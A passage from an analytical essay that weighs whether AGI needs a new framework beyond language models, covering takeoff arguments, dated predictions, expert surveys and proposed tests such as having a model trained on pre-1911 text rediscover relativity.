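Testing takes a lot of work, though, because someone has to write the training code, find out why the first runs fail, and compare the result fairly with a well-tuned transformer. A small team can now do much more of this than it could in 2020. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that language models speed up work there by a factor of roughly 1.7. If they sped up work on alternatives as much, the search would still go faster overall as long as they drew away less than 41 per cent of its effort (1 − 1/1.7). The speedup for alternatives could well be smaller, because Anthropic's researchers are improving a kind of system that they know thoroughly and that their models can explain in detail.

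Computing power is a more dependable benefit. Demand for language models has helped pay for chips that a new framework might also use, although one that needed special brain-like hardware could not use most of them. A reply to Byrnes's essay estimates that the brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that a training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. At the 2025 price, $1 billion would buy 5,000 such runs.

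Even so, that reply's writer would put the chance of a new framework within ten years at no more than about 25 per cent if cheap computing and greater investment were the only reasons to expect one. Alexander's formula gives the same figure for an advance that last happened 30 years ago. The writer thinks language models raise the chance, especially because a new framework could build on them. Another reader disagrees, arguing that if language models fail, the main reason for expecting AGI soon disappears, and that neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's method without finding it.

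### A sudden takeoff without language models

Byrnes thinks language models will make little difference to the search for a new framework, but that the result will still be sudden. He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit in a small genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets. He thinks the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated throughout, that nobody yet understands.

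Byrnes guesses that a machine using this algorithm could reach human level after training on something like a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. Going from the method's first impressive result to superintelligence would then take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work, over two years at most. *AI 2027* assumes that the same step takes millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

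He expects so short a gap because the two kinds of system learn differently. Language models begin by imitating people, so they become useful early but approach the limit of what people know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games from self-play. Most of the work would be in reaching the level of a skilled human, and the same learning process would then take the system further.

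This would be a takeoff without an intelligence explosion, at least to begin with. Byrnes borrows a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of improving.

People who expect language models to lead to an intelligence explosion think that AI will get harder to improve, but that AI will increase the effort going into it faster than the difficulty grows. Byrnes expects the difficulty to drop when someone finds the right method, so progress would be fast even if the effort stayed the same, and AI that improved itself would only shorten an already short period.

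The brain is proof that a far more efficient way of learning is possible, but not that the method is simple enough for a small team to find or that nothing difficult remains after the first success. One critic points out that Byrnes supports these more controversial claims mainly with intuition. Another suspects that the cortex does much the same job as a transformer and that other parts of the brain supply what a transformer lacks, in which case AGI might be a language model with additions. In a June 2026 note on his earlier essay *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes stood by his position but regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that language models might keep getting better without becoming general, as chess programs do.

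Byrnes accepts that language models will probably help people find the new method, but he puts them in the same category as Google or PyTorch, a popular code library for building neural networks. One of his own examples now counts against that comparison. He cited the Riemann hypothesis to explain how a simple idea could stay hidden despite great rewards for finding it, and doubted that even billions of dollars would necessarily have solved the problem. A year later, Alpöge credited Claude with tens of contributions to a proof. Unlike PyTorch, then, a language model can suggest steps in an argument, so "helpful research tool" is no longer an adequate description. This doesn't show that a language model could find the core of intelligence, which is a much vaguer target than a conjecture.

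If Byrnes is right about the rest, language models can make a large difference to the date only before the breakthrough. After it, a team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years, and tools that doubled the team's speed would save only one year. The time before anyone knows which method to work on is much longer and less certain.

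## Which observations would tell the two views apart?

Most new AI results do little to settle whether a new framework is needed, because both sides expected them. Sarma and colleagues point out that people who think scaling is enough and people who think it isn't both expect benchmark scores to keep rising. The two sides disagree about whether the gains will carry over to truly new tasks.

### How much should a result change anyone's mind?

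A result supports one view only if it was more probable on that view than on the other. By Bayes's rule,

new odds = old odds × P(result | current framework is enough) / P(result | new framework is needed).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a believer in the current framework gave a language model a 0.9 probability of setting a record on a coding test, and a sceptic gave it 0.7. If the model sets the record, that multiplies the odds in favour of the current framework by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Five independent results like this would multiply the odds by 3.5. A single result that the believer gave a probability of 0.3 and the sceptic 0.03 would multiply them by 10. For someone who started at even odds, the five records would raise the probability that the current framework is enough to 78 per cent, and the single surprising result would raise it to 91 per cent.

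Five records set by the same model are not independent evidence, because one improvement in training may explain them all. Together they might be only slightly stronger evidence than a single record.

Failure at a very hard test is also weak evidence, because neither side thought success was likely. It changes the odds only by a factor of 0.7/0.97, or about 0.72.

In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, for example, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30 per cent, according to Sarma and colleagues. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts, it favours the optimistic quarter by a factor of 2.7. The factor might have been larger if the survey had asked about 2026. But the question was about timing, so the result mainly shows who was right about the pace of AI in mathematics.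 Someone who expected the solution to come from a new framework could also have given the high figure.

Scores that stop rising can mislead as well. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere checked 250 physics answers that benchmarks had marked wrong. Only 12 contained real physics errors. Many of the others had been marked wrong because of flawed questions, wrong reference answers or bad grading. One model had scored about 32 per cent on a test called CritPt, but it solved 94.4 per cent of the 54 problems the researchers kept, within four attempts. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the first largely reflected the test rather than a ceiling on the model's ability.

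### Predictions that have come due

Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, complains that sceptics redefine reasoning when AI gets better at it, while enthusiasts say "not yet" about every gap. Both are harder to do after making a specific, dated prediction.

Gary Marcus's best-known prediction does not specify an observation that would settle it. He published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and progress continued. But Marcus was arguing for hybrid systems that combine deep learning with symbolic methods, and developers have since built some, so both sides can claim to have been right.

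Yann LeCun made a more precise claim in January 2022. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Language models could soon say what happens to the object. His example was itself on the web by then, but they could answer variations on it too. His prediction was clearly wrong, and it was a useful test because he had said exactly what models could not learn. His 2024 forecast, that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and might take much longer, is much harder to test because hardly any result before the 2030s could contradict it.

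People who expected AGI soon have a longer record of failed predictions. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in the 1970s that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century did not come true either. One analysis cited by Sarma and colleagues found, from limited data, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked.

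Some current forecasts are more specific. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Dario Amodei predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Language models have arguably reached that level in mathematics, but his prediction covers several fields and runs until January 2028. Nautilus reports that some other developers, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, have retreated from promises that AGI was imminent.

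*AI 2027* is easier to grade because it predicts what will happen and when. The AI Futures Project checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable quantities had progressed at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By late 2026, the scenario had been more accurate about how much AI helps researchers than about how soon AI can replace them.

In December 2024 Marcus made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and the loser gives money to charity. The tasks include writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. Because eight tasks are enough, Brundage could win without the discovery. Although the bet is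 a good test of how quickly AI improves, he could also win with a hybrid system of the kind Marcus recommends, so it is a poor test of whether AI needs a new framework.

### What experts expect

Surveys have a similar problem, because most ask when AGI will arrive and not how. An expert who answers "2047" may think scaling will take that long, or may expect someone to find a new framework in 2040.

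In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that about three-quarters of the researchers it surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is strong evidence that most of them didn't believe scaling alone would be enough. It is weaker evidence that they thought AI needs a new framework, since someone who expects continual learning to fill the gap could give the same answer. They also answered before the results of 2026.

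The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel again in April and May 2026, before the Riemann proof and most of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The survey counted AI as AGI only if it did better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

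Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two descriptions sound almost equivalent. Sarma and colleagues put more trust in the direction of change, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site uses a lower bar for AGI. This shift means that AI has progressed faster than forecasters expected, but a sceptic can accept this and still think that the last step requires a breakthrough.

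### Could a model from 1911 discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a test whose result the two sides should predict differently. Developers would train a model on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. Hassabis suggested this at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and expects AI to pass within ten years, according to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026). *The Einstein Test* (2025) had already proposed a similar test, in which machines try to reproduce famous discoveries, and argued that success would be a strong sign of superintelligence.

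The value of a new concept may take decades to become clear, but physicists can assess a model's answer to this test at once because they already know that relativity was worth discovering.

Some researchers are confident that language models will fail. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, says he thinks they are good at induction (finding a rule that fits many cases) and are quickly mastering deduction (working out what follows from given rules). But he thinks they are "structurally incapable" of abduction (proposing a new explanation), the leap that produces new axioms. He accepts that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.

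Zahavy's main argument is that Einstein had almost no data to learn from. Newton's theory predicted the planets' orbits very accurately, apart from a tiny shift in Mercury's that astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had little error to reduce, and might have proposed an undiscovered planet too. Einstein started instead by imagining a person in free fall, who would not feel gravity. Zahavy thinks a machine would need a physically realistic world model to have that thought. But people have written about falling bodies for centuries, and his argument does not rule out that a model could construct such a thought experiment from text.

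Developers have already tried versions of the test. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily based on an article in Nature, describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that independent researcher Michael Hla trained only on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of experiments that physicists of the time could not explain. When he described the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. That is close to the idea of a photon, but the model did not develop it. It failed in most cases and seemed to be imitating the language of old physics books.

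This failure is weak evidence for Zahavy's claim. Hla's prompts included Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which supplies much of the leap, so the model also failed at the part that Zahavy thinks a language model could do. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists Hla's GPT-1900 at 3.3 billion weights, and few people on either side would have expected such a small model to discover relativity. If believers in the current framework had given it a 0.2 per cent chance of success and sceptics 0.1 per cent, its failure should change the odds between the two views by about 0.1 per cent.

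A better experiment would run the same model twice, once with Einstein's assumptions and once without them. If the model derived the theory only when it had the assumptions, Zahavy's account would gain support. If it succeeded both times, he would be wrong. If it failed both times, the model would be too weak to test his claim.

### Why the test is hard to run

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether it could learn from a few examples to write programs in Python, a language invented about 60 years later. Given 100 attempts at each problem, it solved some, but all its correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, it saw a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, and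 wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That requires some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. Scores improved slowly as the models got larger, but remained far below those of similar models trained on the web.

Later knowledge can also leak into the training data, for example through a modern introduction to an old book or a file with the wrong date. Talkie's answers include facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Software that scans old books makes many errors, and Levine and colleagues found that the more accurate modern systems sometimes insert modern facts. They also used Claude to train talkie to hold a conversation, which was another way modern habits could enter the model.

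*A Language Model from 1913* compares how well such models predict text from before and after their cutoff dates. Talkie needs 41 per cent more bits to encode the later text. The difference would probably be smaller if a lot of later text had leaked into its training data. But the figure is an average, so a few facts could still have leaked, and a few could be enough to reveal relativity.

The shortage of old text is a more basic problem. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Present methods therefore cannot train a model like GPT-6 Astra on old text alone. Supporters of the current framework can blame any failure on the lack of data, while a sceptic can reply that Einstein needed far less text. Someone who read 50,000 words a day for 20 years would get through 365 million words, roughly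 a five-hundredth of what talkie trained on. The test measures both data efficiency and invention, so a failure does not show which was missing.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by hiding a discovery from a modern model instead of removing it from the training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes such an experiment with a model of 20 billion weights. The model had to say which of two explanations reinterpreted a theory, as Einstein's account of moving bodies reinterpreted Lorentz's. It was right in 87 per cent of trials when the descriptions used the usual names, but in only 48 per cent, no better than guessing, when every name was replaced. The exception was relativity, which the model still got right every time because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the variables are called.

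Accuracy also fell, from 83 to 25 per cent, on the two of the five cases that were invented for the experiment. The model could hardly have remembered those, so remembering the history cannot explain the whole drop. Meaningful names must help the model understand a problem as well as recognise it. The model was small, and it only had to choose between explanations that people had written.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving AI artificial worlds with hidden laws that no book describes. This would also answer the objection that physics may have no simple theories left to find, since the researchers would know that their world had one. 张 reports an early experiment of this kind, in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned to predict the orbits,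 but when the researchers looked for the law behind its predictions, they found a different, incorrect law for each system. Good predictions therefore do not guarantee that a model has found the simple rule behind them. But this was a specialised model of orbits, and it could not propose and test formulas the way Astra proposed and tested the rules of its games.

### Other tests

A company could also test lasting learning by giving a model and a new employee the same unfamiliar job for six months and comparing how much each improves. According to Heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis says that today's AI has a "goldfish brain" because it forgets what it looks up after each session. If notes and longer contexts still let the model improve as much as the employee, that would be evidence against the need for a new framework.

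A test of open-ended research would have to let the model choose the question. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems and exposed small errors in some of the experts' own solutions, but people had chosen the problems. In a separate trial, a researcher let ChatGPT and Claude pick a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper together. They finished a draft in hours, and people then needed weeks to check it. The physicist Suvrat Raju thinks current models lack "scientific taste", the ability to choose a question worth studying. A fair test would mix models' proposals with researchers' proposals, hide who wrote each one, carry out a randomly chosen subset, and judge the results a few years later.

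The most direct evidence would be an AI system producing a new framework for AI. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that scaling is unlikely to produce a new framework in any science. It gives the example of a system trained on electrical and magnetic measurements, which might have predicted them perfectly without discovering radio, which followed from Maxwell's simpler theory. But according to 张, Mullainathan regards the AI result on an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture by Erdős as real conceptual progress, because the system introduced its own small abstractions, though it still combined ideas from the existing literature.

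If rival laboratories adopted an AI-made framework, that would be good evidence that it works, since they have no reason to adopt one that doesn't. The framework should also predict something new. According to Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), general relativity first explained the known shift in Mercury's orbit, but physicists also wanted a prediction. The theory predicted the bending of starlight, which astronomers measured at an eclipse in 1919. A new framework for AI would be more convincing if it predicted how well a large model would perform before anyone trained it.

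| Test | If the current framework is enough | If a new framework is needed | What could mislead | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with an early cutoff rediscovers a later theory | Larger models succeed | Models fail unless the answer leaks | Leaks, hints, too little old text | Mostly failures, by small models |
| Lasting learning on the job | Notes, long contexts and retraining keep pace with people | Improvement soon levels off | Retraining may look like learning in use | Notes help on some tasks, but weights stay fixed |
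| Human-like data efficiency | Trained models need few examples even of unfamiliar tasks | They need few examples only of familiar kinds of task | Undisclosed practice on similar tasks | Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, after an unknown amount of practice |
| Open-ended research without a verifier | Quality rises along with checkable skills | Judgement stays far behind | Biased judges, small budgets | The original authors rejected both results in the test by Kirgis and colleagues |
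| Others adopt a framework that an AI originated | Likely in time | People must supply the main idea | Secrecy about who had the idea | No confirmed case |
| Progress keeps accelerating while computing power grows at a steady rate | Acceleration continues as AI does more research | It fades as the framework's gains run out | More staff and data, tuning to benchmarks | METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, with much uncertainty |

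The last test is more informative about an intelligence explosion than about generality. If progress slowed, the cause might be a shortage of experiments rather than a fault in the framework. The test of an AI-made framework is also one-sided. If an AI invented a successor to the current framework, it would show that language models can make an advance sceptics thought they couldn't, and also that a better framework was possible.

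### What would make each side concede?

In March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic, Carlini asked anyone who thinks language models have a fundamental limit to "pre-commit now to a specific line" that would change their mind if a model crossed it. In about 2021 he had himself wrongly thought that next-token prediction would never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs or build an internal world model.

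He offered several lines that a sceptic might draw, such as learning a new board game from its rules or producing something better than anything in the training data. He thought models had already partly crossed most of them. He considered generating new knowledge the hardest line to cross, but admitted that it is hard to define, because new ideas are usually old ones applied to different problems. The Riemann proof illustrates this difficulty: it is certainly new knowledge, but a sceptic who meant new concepts doesn't have to accept that it crosses the line.

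In 2024, Chollet committed to the test of whether models adapt to truly new tasks, and he has since partly changed his view. A model that proposed Einstein's assumptions without hints or any access to relativity would refute Zahavy's claim about what language models can't do. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make people with long timelines reconsider: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and the automation of more than half of AI research. Half is about twice the share that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026, by the company's own measure.

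On the other side, Carlini said he would become much more sceptical of rapid growth if nobody showed within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the output of the current one. Developers now do this routinely with the help of verifiers. But the test was easy to pass, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained a model on the model's own correct answers when Carlini wrote. Amodei would be wrong if models mastered everything a program can check but only part of the rest. Several more years in which models do superhuman mathematics but show poor research judgement would fit that description.

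Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If the resulting models are still unreliable at unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning and long tasks, the case for a new framework will be stronger. Supporters of scaling could always respond to a failure by asking for a larger model, so they would need to say in advance what size of model would change their minds if it failed.
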